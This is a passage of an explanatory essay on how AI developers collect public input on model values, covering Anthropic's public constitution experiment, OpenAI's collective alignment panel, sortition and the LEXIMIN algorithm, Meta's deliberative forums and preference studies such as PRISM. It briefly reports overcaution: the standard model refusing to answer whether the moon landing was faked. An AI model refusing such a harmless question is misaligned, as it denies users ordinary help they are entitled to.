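Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The "public" model used the participants' rules and the "standard" model used Anthropic's. The researchers trained both with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model picks which of two answers better fits a principle. Those choices replace human ratings of harmlessness in preference training.

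| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

An Elo score summarises how often raters preferred one model to another. A gap of 22 points means they would choose the standard model about 53 per cent of the time, a lead that is only just statistically significant. (The paper labels this score "harmfulness" in its table but discusses it as harmlessness.) The two models were practically equal in ability and helpfulness.

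The clearest difference was in social bias. One test, BBQ, uses questions that can't be answered from the information provided to measure whether a model relies on stereotypes. The public model was less biased on all nine dimensions tested. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which fits the participants' rule about accessibility.

Another test compared the models' answers to opinion-survey questions with those of Americans across the political spectrum. The public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of every political group than the other model's were. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model declined more often to give an opinion. The participants had asked for an impartial model, which is different from one that shares their politics.

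The models also differed in tone. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained at length why scientists consider it real, and the standard model refused to answer. In response to a complaint about a shopper with too many items in the quick checkout line, the public model suggested giving people the benefit of the doubt, while the standard model said that negative judgements about someone's shopping were not constructive. Huang and colleagues wrote some of their prompts to bring out such differences, so these examples can't show how common the differences are.

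Nobody measured directly whether either model followed its constitution. The bias scores and the examples are consistent with the public's rules having an effect, but a participant who proposed a rule couldn't learn whether the model followed it. The constitution also didn't rank its rules, so it didn't settle what the model should do when friendliness and objectivity conflicted, and the participants had no influence over how the model handled such conflicts. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares models to judges, who have to balance competing interests when statutes and precedents don't settle a case.

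### Minorities and divisive questions

A common objection to representative samples is that they let the majority decide. Group-aware consensus only partly addresses this, because it protects a minority only if the voting patterns show it as a separate group. Suppose ten of the 386 people in the smaller opinion group are blind. If all ten reject a statement that everyone else in the group accepts, the group's agreement falls by less than three percentage points.

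The rule about disabilities shows that majorities can be considerate. But people with disabilities needed everyone else's goodwill to get that rule, and a less popular minority could not count on such goodwill. Equal votes are hardest to defend on questions that matter far more to a minority than to anyone else, such as how a model should describe blind people.

Small minorities are also hard to measure. In a random sample of 1,000 people, the margin of error for the whole group is about 3 points. A minority that makes up 1 per cent of the population would have about ten people in the sample, with a margin of about 31 points. A developer could recruit 100 of them, which would cut the margin to about 10 points, and then give each of their answers a tenth of the usual weight. The developer would know much better what the minority thinks, but the minority would still have only 1 per cent of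 the vote.

Requiring wide agreement also gives a model the least guidance on the questions that people disagree about most. If 70 per cent of each opinion group wanted the plain tobacco plan, that rule would score 0.49 and fail. The opposite rule, with 30 per cent support in each group, would score 0.09 and fail too. The model would still have to respond, so its existing tendencies or the developer's preferences would decide how.

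### OpenAI's international panel

OpenAI has asked people about specific replies instead of asking them for rules. By February 2025 it had run pilot studies with around 1,000 people, which it conceded were "not reflecting broad perspectives yet". That August it published the results of a larger effort to collect public input, called collective alignment.

About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part. They could write in their own language but had to be able to read English. About a third lived in the United States, which has roughly 4 per cent of the world's population, and others lived in countries including Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. Such a mix can skew a panel's result. In the tobacco example, a panel with a third of its members from the more permissive country would split evenly, although only 41.5 per cent of the world's adults want the plain plan. OpenAI calls its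 panel diverse, and acknowledges that the English requirement and other criteria introduced selection bias.

Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 requests on subjects where the ideal behaviour is debatable, ranked four possible replies to each and explained the ranking, all without reading the Model Spec. OpenAI generated three of the four replies to cover a range of opinions about the best answer, and the fourth came from its GPT-4o model. One request, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment*, was for a steamy novella about honeymooners in Santorini.

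OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about where to set limits on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

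The 80 per cent figure is less impressive than it sounds. It probably counts pairs of replies, in which case random ranking would produce agreement half the time. The Model Spec also leaves room for interpretation, and OpenAI says that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it read the document. Some of the agreement may therefore be between the participants and the people whose preferences OpenAI used in that training.

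OpenAI tried an automated process and a human one for turning the disagreements into proposals. In the automated process, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Spec and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the human process, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes, and a model checked them against the participants' written reasons. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point the automated process missed. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the proposals but did not check with the participants that the final wording reflected what they meant.

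OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces one of the changes that OpenAI adopted, which mainly clarified an existing rule. The Model Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content". The new wording allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", regardless of the topic, politician or party. The content still may not exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group to manipulate them.

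OpenAI turned down or put off two more substantial proposals. Many participants wanted the model to tailor political content to particular audiences, but the company considered large-scale targeting of individuals too risky. OpenAI also forbids political campaigns to use its tools for individualised or segmented messages, even if a person reviews them first. A large share of participants supported erotica for consenting adults. According to OwnYourAI, this already matched OpenAI's intentions, but the company wanted to do more research and develop safeguards first.

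A few months later, OpenAI's expert council unanimously opposed the company's planned adult mode. This was roughly the opposite of the advice on erotica that OpenAI had received from a broad panel. The panel's participants had ranked replies to individual requests and did not have to consider children's safety or emotional reliance on a chatbot, the kinds of risk OpenAI had recruited the experts to think about. But OpenAI had not chosen the experts to speak for the adults who wanted the feature. The company had published no rule for deciding between the two groups, and made the decision itself.

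### Later changes to the Model Spec

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the version of the Model Spec released on 12 September 2025 included several improvements based on the collective alignment process. The company's notes on the updates of October 2025, December 2025 and August 2026 describe changes on topics such as mental health and teenage users, but do not mention another round of collective alignment. In March 2026 OpenAI said it was investing in collective alignment, but reported no new results.

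The largest revision came on 29 October 2026, when OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI kept the chain of command, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company still says that it writes the document and sets the boundaries. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. He regretted that OpenAI had cut back its guidance on loving humanity and being curious, which the company had classed as matters of style.

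*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the balance it struck. The article mentions no survey behind the changes. An open invitation takes little effort and can bring in good criticism, but respondents choose themselves and tend to have spare time and strong opinions, so even a very large response would not show what most users think.

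### People offline and questions set in advance

An online survey can't reach the roughly two billion people who are not online, most of whom live in poorer countries. A model can still affect them, for instance if a clinic uses it to summarise the notes of a patient who has never owned a phone. Weighting doesn't help if the sample contains nobody like that patient, because there are no responses to give more weight to. A developer could send interviewers to people's homes, as many national surveys do, but each response would cost far more.

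Many people who are online would still have failed OpenAI's language requirement or Anthropic's familiarity screen. For communities with little experience of AI, Huang and colleagues recommend more teaching about what the systems can do, more time, and materials that suit the local language and culture. This seems better than excluding people, although whoever does the teaching may influence the opinions the developer is trying to collect.

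The people in a sample also have little control over what they are asked. Anthropic's participants could propose their own rules, but OpenAI chose both the requests and the replies its participants ranked, and it acknowledges that its choice of requests shaped the feedback. Participants who disliked all four replies still had to rank them, though they could explain their objections in writing and propose their own criteria for a good reply.

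People also made most of these judgements quickly and alone. Participants in OpenAI's study compared the four replies to each request without hearing from anyone who would be affected. OpenAI says that learning how people weigh principles against each other would require methods with more context and more time for deliberation. Giving 1,000 people several days of evidence and discussion would be slow and expensive, so a developer that wants an informed public view usually has to work with a much smaller group.

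## Selecting people by lot

A developer that wants a small group to spend several days on a question can choose the members by lot, a method called sortition. Ancient Athens filled most of its public offices this way. Many governments now use it for citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear evidence, discuss a question and make recommendations. In *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (2021), Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues count more than 40 organisations running such assemblies in over 25 countries, and credit two Irish assemblies with leading to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion.

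A lottery gives everyone in the pool the same chance of a seat, but the people chosen may not reflect the population. If half of a country's adults are women, a plain draw of 100 adults will produce at least 60 women or at least 60 men about 6 per cent of the time. A representative sample matches the population's make-up but doesn't necessarily give everyone an equal chance, since a survey firm can fill its quotas with whoever signs up first. Most modern assemblies try to achieve both equal chances and a representative membership.

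### The case for a lottery

Many defenders of sortition value it because it treats people as equals. Nobody has to show that they deserve a seat, and money or fame doesn't improve anyone's chances. Flanigan and colleagues quote the scholar Fredrik Engelstad, who considered this equal treatment the strongest moral argument for sortition.

A lottery gives everyone an equal chance of a seat, but only the people selected get a say. If 1,000 seats were filled by lot from the world's nearly six billion adults, each person's chance would be about one in six million. The lottery is fair only in the sense that it treats everyone's claim to a seat as equal. That suits the tobacco default, since few people have an exceptional stake in it. It is less suitable for a rule on imitating living artists, because an illustrator whose income depends on the rule would be no more likely to get a seat than someone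 with little stake in it.

Lotteries also make it hard for interested parties to pack a group with allies. Procaccia's *Citizens' Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy* compares an assembly to a legislature whose members have all agreed not to seek another term. Such legislators owe nothing to a party or an outside interest, so they can vote as they think right. A company that picks its own expert council can avoid people who might make trouble, but not if it has to accept whoever is drawn by lot. A lottery protects only the choice of members, however. Someone who wants a particular outcome can still try to influence the question, the briefing papers or the list of speakers, and members who are new to a subject may be easier to steer than experts.

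Assemblies also give people time to learn. *Reimagining Democracy for AI* describes the aim as a small model of the population with the time, information and resources "to deliberate wisely". Forty people spending 25 hours each use the same total time as 1,000 people spending one hour each. This is a good argument for a small group but not specifically for a lottery, since a group of illustrators or psychiatrists could also spend 25 hours on the question. A lottery gives outsiders less reason to suspect that somebody picked the members for their opinions.

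### Random invitations, then quotas

Organisers usually select an assembly in two stages. They first invite thousands of randomly chosen people, of whom typically 2 to 5 per cent accept, and then draw the members from these volunteers. Some groups, such as graduates, accept more often than others, so organisers set quotas that roughly match each group's share of the population.

Suppose 800 graduates and 200 non-graduates volunteer for 100 seats, in a country where 40 per cent of adults are graduates. A plain draw would give every volunteer a 10 per cent chance, but about 80 of the 100 members would be graduates. If the organisers instead reserve 40 seats for graduates and 60 for non-graduates, the chances are:

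graduate: 40 / 800 = 5%

non-graduate: 60 / 200 = 30%

The organisers can give every volunteer an equal chance of being selected or choose a group with the right make-up, but they can't do both. A graduate might reasonably object to having a sixth of another volunteer's chance.

The quotas look fairer if the calculation starts with the invitations. If the organisers sent 25,000 letters at random, about 10,000 went to graduates and 15,000 to non-graduates. Forty of those graduates and 60 of those non-graduates got a seat, or 0.4 per cent of each group. The quotas have restored the equal chances that the groups' different acceptance rates had removed. They do this by letting a few willing non-graduates stand in for the many who ignored the letter and may think differently. *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021), a post on the sortition blog Equality by Lot, therefore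 says that quotas only "supposedly" compensate for an unrepresentative group of volunteers.

### Making the chances as equal as possible

With a single quota category, the 5 and 30 per cent are unavoidable. Real assemblies often have six or seven categories, such as age, gender and region, and many panels can then satisfy the quotas. How organisers choose among those panels affects each volunteer's chance of being selected.

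In a simple example, a panel of two must include one man and one woman, and one person under 40 and one over. Three younger women, three older men, one younger man and one older woman volunteer. Ten panels meet the quotas. Nine pair a younger woman with an older man, and the other pairs the younger man with the older woman. If the organisers pick one of the ten at random, the younger man and the older woman each have a 10 per cent chance of being picked, while everyone else has a 30 per cent chance. But the organisers could give the panel with the younger man and the older woman a 25 per cent chance and split the remaining 75 per cent equally among the other nine. Every volunteer would then have a 25 per cent chance.

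Flanigan and colleagues designed an algorithm, LEXIMIN, that finds such probabilities for real assemblies, which have far too many possible panels to list. It starts with a few panels that meet the quotas and calculates the fairest way to divide the probability among them. "Fairest" here means raising the lowest chance of any volunteer as far as the quotas allow, then the second-lowest, and so on. The algorithm then searches for another panel that would make the chances fairer, adds it and recalculates, repeating this until no panel would help. Finally, it draws one panel at random using the resulting probabilities.

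The researchers compared LEXIMIN with an older algorithm on data from ten real assemblies. The older algorithm added people one at a time, avoiding choices that seemed likely to break a quota later, and did not account for anyone's overall chance of selection. In one assembly, 1,727 people had volunteered for 110 seats, so an equal chance would have been 6.4 per cent. The older algorithm gave at least one volunteer a chance of no more than 0.03 per cent, while the lowest chance under LEXIMIN was 2.6 per cent. Across the ten assemblies, LEXIMIN's lowest chance was between 26 and 65 per cent of an equal chance.

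The method can also be easy to check. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers turned the result into a list of 1,000 panels, some of them duplicates, and picked one by drawing three digits from lottery machines. A volunteer who was on 47 of the panels could see that their chance of being selected was 4.7 per cent.

According to *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024), LEXIMIN is vulnerable to volunteers who lie about themselves, because it raises low chances without limiting high ones. In the earlier example, a graduate who hid their degree would raise their chance from 5 to almost 30 per cent. An alternative that limits the highest chance often leaves many volunteers with no chance at all. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) proposes making the draw as random as the quotas permit, so that the result depends only on the quotas, which organisers already have to justify.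 For the panel of two, that would mean giving each of the ten panels an equal chance and accepting that some volunteers have a 10 per cent chance of selection and others 30 per cent.

None of these methods corrects badly chosen quotas. As *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) notes, a panel can have the right numbers of women and of young people but the wrong number of young women.

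### Meta's Community Forums

The largest deliberations on how chatbots should behave have been the Community Forums that Meta, the owner of Facebook, runs with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. They use Deliberative Polling, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the late 1980s. The organisers survey people, let them discuss the subject and put questions to experts, and then survey them again.

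*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the first forum on generative AI, held in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States over a weekend in October 2023. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 16,344 members of its online panels, of whom 5,476 were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of these, and 1,545 attended. They assigned the 1,502 interested people they had not invited to a control group that only answered surveys, and 1,108 of that group completed the second survey.

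People join YouGov's panels by choice and nobody drew names from the whole population, so this was not strictly sortition. YouGov weighted the results to match each country's adults on characteristics such as age, gender and education.

Participants met in small video groups. Software managed the queue of speakers, prompted quiet members to talk and took each group through 38 proposals with arguments for and against. The groups also wrote questions for panels of experts with competing views. The table below gives the percentage in favour of four proposals before and after the weekend. An asterisk means participants' average rating, on a scale from 0 to 10, moved significantly further in that direction than the control group's.

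| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations, even if the user isn't told | 42 → 30* | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38* | 44 → 34* |
| Use past conversations if the user is told and can delete them | 77 → 83* | 78 → 81 | 75 → 88* | 67 → 78* |
| Make chatbots as humanlike as possible if the user is told | 53 → 63 | 53 → 58 | 46 → 62* | 47 → 52 |
| Allow any use, including romance, if the user is told | 38 → 38 | 26 → 37* | 30 → 37 | 37 → 37 |

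Participants became warier of chatbots that use personal data secretly and more comfortable with chatbots that ask first. Their opinions on most subjects changed little. Chang and colleagues compared changes in participants' ratings of 36 proposals with changes in the control group's ratings. Participants' ratings changed significantly more on seven proposals in Brazil, eight in Germany, eleven in Spain and four in the United States. These are 30 of 144 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about seven. The forum therefore changed some opinions, but the largest of these shifts was only 1.15 points on the 10-point scale.

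Some of the shift came from people who had been undecided. German support for allowing romance rose by 11 points, while opposition stayed at about 50 per cent and the share who didn't know fell by 9 points.

The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose by 4 to 9 percentage points in every country. This may be because they understood AI better, since they also did better on most factual questions about chatbots, or because they had spent a pleasant weekend at an event organised by an AI company. The comparison with the control group covered the proposals but not this question.

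Meta hasn't reported changing a model as a result of its community forums on AI. Broxmeyer (2024), writing as Meta's governance director in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, said the company was publishing the results so that other companies, researchers and governments could benefit. A Meta employee told the news site Democracy Technologies that the commitment was "very real" but that the company was still working out how to bring such input into its systems. Anthropic's experiment with 1,002 Americans did produce a trained model, but it involved no discussion between participants.

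### Was it the lottery or the discussion?

The control group makes it possible to estimate the forum's effect on opinions. German participants' average rating for secretly humanlike chatbots fell from 2.76 to 2.07, but the control group's rating also fell, from 3.53 to 3.02, and the difference between the two falls was not significant. Without a control group, Meta would probably have attributed the whole change to the forum.

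Only 39 per cent of those invited to the forum came, while 74 per cent of the control group finished its surveys, so the people who dropped out may have differed from those who took part. Forum participants also read briefings, watched videos and heard experts, while the control group did none of this. The comparison therefore measures the effect of the whole weekend and can't isolate what people learned from talking to one another.

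Measuring the effect of selection by lot would require one group drawn by lot and another chosen differently, with both holding the same discussions. No published forum on AI has done this. Data from the German forum suggest that who attends can matter as much as what they discuss. Before the forum, the participants and the control group differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals, although both consisted of YouGov members who had said they were interested. On romance, the participants averaged 3.77 and the control group 4.83. This gap was larger than the forum's effect on almost every proposal. After the forum, the participants' average moved closer to the control group's, perhaps partly because unusually low averages tend to rise when researchers ask again.

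### Later forums and assemblies

Stanford has since run several more deliberations on AI.

| Date | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 887 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | How AI agents should personalise their help and interact with users |
| October 2025 | 202 across the United States and 52 in Colorado | Colorado's law on automated decisions |
| November 2025 | 503 in India and the United States | What AI agents should do, and under what controls |

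The 2024 figure comes from Meta's *Community Forums*, though Landemore puts it at more than 1,000. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes the Colorado deliberation, which was about systems that make decisions on things such as loans, not about chatbots.

Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal supported the November 2025 forum. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants liked agents for low-risk tasks but were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to those tasks if the user had to approve the final step. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of guessing. Developers could use these findings to set an agent's default behavior. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports the same findings but doesn't list any change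 to a model or product. Stanford planned another forum for 2026, with more companies.

Governments have held deliberations that came closer to a lottery. In 2024, Belgium convened 60 residents drawn by lot to discuss Europe's approach to AI, and Taiwan texted random phone numbers to recruit participants for a poll on using AI to protect the integrity of information. Both deliberations dealt with public policy, so their natural audience was a government rather than a developer.

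### A global assembly on the pace of AI

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said that development of the most powerful models should slow down. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, argue that a global citizens' assembly could help make that happen.

They compare the race to a stag hunt, a problem in game theory in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but any of them can catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, and a hunter settles for a hare only if they doubt the others. Suppose a lab values a shared slowdown at *S*, racing at *R*, and slowing down while others race at *L*. If *p* is its confidence that the others will slow down, it should do so when

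pS + (1 − p)L > R

If S is 10, R is 6 and L is 0, the lab needs to be more than 60 per cent confident to slow down without being forced, so something has to raise its confidence. Landemore and Tang say this takes verification and a witness that every side finds credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access to their systems, but the labs appoint the evaluators and set the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival government has little reason to trust the evaluators. An assembly that resembles humanity and is independent of both labs and governments would be a more credible witness.

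The argument depends on everybody preferring the stag. If a government values winning the race alone at 12, it will keep racing even when it is certain the others have stopped, so reassurance won't help. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) quotes a US Federal Trade Commission official as saying, "We need to win this SI race absolutely" (SI stands for superintelligence). It also reports that President Trump threatened AI companies with prosecution and regulation if they tried to slow down. An assembly might change such preferences through public pressure, but that mechanism differs from the one in the stag hunt. The assembly would also need members from China and the United States who could speak freely, which no lottery can ensure.

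A month earlier, Landemore had proposed a three-tier process in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. In the first tier, AI companies would use their models to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI, and draft a statement within months. The second would be an online discussion among people around the world. The third would consist of local and national assemblies, followed by a global one that could approve, amend or replace the earlier drafts. Ideally, the United Nations would convene the global assembly. No court could enforce the result, but Landemore expects it to gain influence gradually, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did.

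The first tier has no lottery and would reach only people who use these products and choose to answer. Landemore concedes that its legitimacy would be limited, and that models may lose some of the world's moral diversity when they summarise what people say. She replies that most early democratic constitutions were written by men alone, and that later generations corrected the exclusion instead of starting again. This is a fair defence of an imperfect first draft, as long as the later tiers take place.

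Tang also argues for assemblies in an interview with Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*. Frazier introduces the interview by saying that polls indicate only broadly how people would judge competing proposals. The Citizens' Track on AI, whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, is a campaign to give community assemblies and global deliberation a place in international AI governance. The campaign launched a white paper in July 2026, sent recommendations for the next UN dialogue on AI governance, and by September was holding workshops to design a toolkit for local assemblies.

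All of this mainly concerns policy, such as how fast AI should advance and who should govern it. An assembly could settle those questions without deciding how a model should answer the tobacco request. But Landemore also asks Anthropic to open the next revision of Claude's constitution to the public, which would bring her process closer to shaping a model's values.

### Objections and replies

Nobody keeps a register of all human beings, but defenders of selection by lot answer that organisers can draw names in stages. The organisers of Germany's 2023 assembly on nutrition first selected municipalities and then sent letters to people living there. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) uses data from that assembly to test ways of dividing the letters among municipalities. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* cites ten European panels that brought together about 2,000 randomly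 selected people from across the EU. For a global assembly on climate in 2021, the organisers drew 100 places from a map of population density, and local groups looked for candidates near each one. These methods give people only roughly equal chances and depend on local recruiters, but they can reach people who have never owned a phone.

The low acceptance rate is harder to overcome. If 4 per cent of people accept, organisers know only the demographics of the other 96 per cent. To raise the rate, they can pay members, cover childcare and write better invitation letters. They can also set quotas for attitudes, as Britain's national climate assembly did for concern about climate change, but only for attitudes that somebody has already measured. Mandatory service, as on a jury, would remove most of the problem, but a company can't compel anyone to attend.

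Even a perfectly drawn assembly can discuss only the questions its organisers choose. Meta chose the countries for its 2023 forum, and none of the forum's 12 questions asked whether a company should ever delay releasing a chatbot. Stanford had an advisory committee check the briefing materials, and academics and nonprofit groups checked those for the 2025 forum. Outside reviewers can spot a biased briefing more easily than a missing question. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the related worry that an assembly might meet too early. A climate assembly in the early 1970s, for example, might have dismissed climate change as a problem for the distant future, and politicians might then have treated the matter as settled.

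An assembly also disbands once it has made its recommendations. If the developer ignores them when it releases a new model a few months later, the assembly is no longer there to object. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises research on AI and democracy for concentrating on temporary groups like these, and urges more attention to lasting publics, which can keep up pressure.

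One reply is to make assemblies permanent. Brussels, Paris and the German-speaking region of Belgium have done this, and Landemore proposed it in 2024 for a global assembly covering AI. A permanent assembly could revisit a decision when circumstances changed, which would also help with the problem of timing. Another reply is to give a temporary assembly work that remains useful after it ends. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that members could set limits in advance on what officials may do quickly in an emergency, and that a later assembly could review whether officials kept to those limits. A developer could use the same arrangement for urgent changes to a model's defaults.

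A drawback of permanent bodies is that lobbyists have more time to cultivate members who serve for years. In the German-speaking region of Belgium, a standing council picks the topics and follows up on recommendations, while separate assemblies drawn by lot deliberate. Council members serve for only 18 months.

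## How the choice of people changes the values recorded

The argument over whom to ask would matter less if every group gave a developer the same answers. Researchers can test whether they do by giving different groups the same task. If smokers, doctors and a cross-section of adults all preferred the same reply to the tobacco request, OpenAI could ask whichever group was cheapest to recruit.

Comparing ratings between groups is difficult when people can talk to a model about anything, because they choose different topics and the topic affects their ratings. Suppose everybody would rate a model 80 out of 100 on recipes and 50 on politics. A group that asks about recipes three-quarters of the time and politics the rest will give it 72.5 on average, while a group with the opposite mix will give it 57.5, even though the two groups agree about how good the model is on each topic.

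Members of the same group also differ from one another, often by more than the groups do. Suppose two groups of equal size give a reply average ratings of 65 and 55, and the ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 25 points. Group membership then explains only a small share of the variation:

variance between groups / total variance = 5² / (5² + 25²) ≈ 4%

If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random member of the more favourable group will rate the reply higher than a random member of the other group only about 61 per cent of the time. The gap can still matter, because a developer that kept only replies averaging more than 60 would keep this one after asking the more favourable group and drop it after asking the other.

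Real groups overlap in much the same way. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore about their basic values. The average gap was 0.354 between cultures and 0.306 between demographic groups, such as old and young, within a culture. *DVMap* (2026) reports that religion, income or occupation predicts some answers in the World Values Survey much better than country does. A panel drawn from many countries could still miss much of the variation if its members were all young graduates.

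### 1,500 people and 21 models

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, describes the best-known attempt to link people's backgrounds to their ratings of chatbots. In late 2023 the researchers recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. About 300 people in Britain and 300 in the United States formed samples matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. For the rest, they set quotas so that each region of the world had similar numbers. Even so, the participants were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

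Participants first described themselves and how they wanted a model to behave. Nearly all wanted factual, fluent and helpful answers, and on average they rated the importance of each between 86 and 89 out of 100. They were divided on whether a model should reflect their values. Those ratings averaged 54 and were spread across the whole scale.

Of the 1,500 participants, 1,396 then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. The researchers asked each person for six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered each opening message in 50 words or fewer. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100, and continued with the highest-rated model.

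Kirk and colleagues used software to sort the opening messages by subject, and 22 topics covered 70 per cent of them. They then tested whether gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted a person's topics, controlling for the type of conversation. Eleven per cent of the links tested were statistically significant, compared with about 1 per cent expected by chance. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men, and older people asked more about elections and travel. Black participants discussed climate change less often than white participants, and people from every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans.

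People of different backgrounds still asked many of the same questions. When the researchers grouped very similar messages, 84 per cent of the groups were at least as diverse as a random draw of participants. In one group, 14 people had asked whether God exists, seven of them religious and seven not. People who sent nearly the same message still preferred different answers, so differences in topic don't explain all the disagreement.

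### How far the rankings move

Kirk and colleagues calculated how often each model beat each of the others. They then ranked the models by how much time someone moving from model to model, usually towards the winner, would spend at each. Google's PaLM 2 was second overall but fell four places among Americans. The smallest Llama 2 model fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa.

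Some of this movement is probably chance. When the researchers repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the top ten models scored so closely that the leader could easily change from one draw to the next. Outside Britain and the United States, about 900 participants were spread across at least five regions, so many of the regional samples can't have been much larger than 100.

A much larger study makes it harder to attribute such shifts to chance. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, compared 28 models using 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, recruited through Prolific, where all three researchers work. Each participant picked a topic, sent the same messages to two unnamed models and chose the better one. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political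 groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it ranked second among the younger group and tenth among the older. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with a 95.6 per cent probability of being the best-liked model. Older people in both countries also ranked Gemini first, so a developer would have found the overall favourite by asking them, but not by asking young Americans.

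These preferences may have little to do with values. About 72 per cent of the conversations were requests for information, and the age groups may have asked about different things. Participants declared a tie 65 per cent of the time when they judged which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10 per cent when they judged which was better overall.

### One group choosing for everyone

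Kirk and colleagues also simulated a decision like the one a developer faces. They put a group of participants "in the seat of power", so everyone in the population got whichever model that group rated highest. The researchers then measured how well that model suited people by the average rating they gave it and how often they preferred it when it gave one of the four answers to an opening message.

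Some of the groups were representative samples of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people. Others consisted of 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 and over. The researchers drew each kind of group many times, because any single draw could be lucky. They counted one way of choosing a group (A) as better than another (B) if it was at least as likely to reach every level of satisfaction, *t*:

P(satisfaction ≥ t | A) ≥ P(satisfaction ≥ t | B), for every t

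By this standard, larger representative groups mostly did better than smaller ones, which were more likely to pick an unpopular model by chance. In the United States, a representative group of 100 people also did better for the population than a group of 100 men. Groups drawn from only one part of the population tended to choose models that suited everyone else less well.

A group of 100 white Americans, however, did better for the US population on average than 100 representative Americans, and worse for people who weren't white. The likely reason is that most Americans are white. Suppose white people are 70 per cent of the population and rate model X at 70 and model Y at 66, while everyone else rates X at 60 and Y at 66. The national average is then 67 for X and 66 for Y. A representative group of 100 has to detect a gap of one point, so it will often choose Y by chance. An all-white group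 sees a gap of four points and will usually choose X. Choosing X instead of Y raises the national average by one point but lowers the average for everyone who isn't white by six.

No choice of model would have satisfied most people. The best model for the US sample was people's first choice only 45 per cent of the time when they saw it beside three others, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random picking. The simulation shows that a model can do well on average and still leave a minority worse off. It can't show how much harm a badly chosen panel would do, because real developers adjust a model instead of choosing one from a list of 21.

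### Two crowds with similar judgements

Other experiments have found that changing the people made little difference. One of them used more of the data from OpenAI's collective alignment survey. Besides ranking replies, its participants had rated criteria for a good reply, including any they wrote themselves, on a scale from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, turned the results into scoring guides, or rubrics, with about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests. A reply earns points for each criterion it meets:

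points = average rating × (number of raters)^¼

The researchers add up the points and divide the sum by the highest possible total. A criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average is worth 5 × 2 = 10 points, the same as a criterion that only its author rated and gave a 10.

To test the rubrics, 685 of the original participants and 297 newcomers from 31 countries ranked new replies to 140 of the requests. In both groups, people preferred the reply with the higher rubric score a little over 60 per cent of the time. The original participants' criteria therefore predicted the newcomers' choices about as well as their own.

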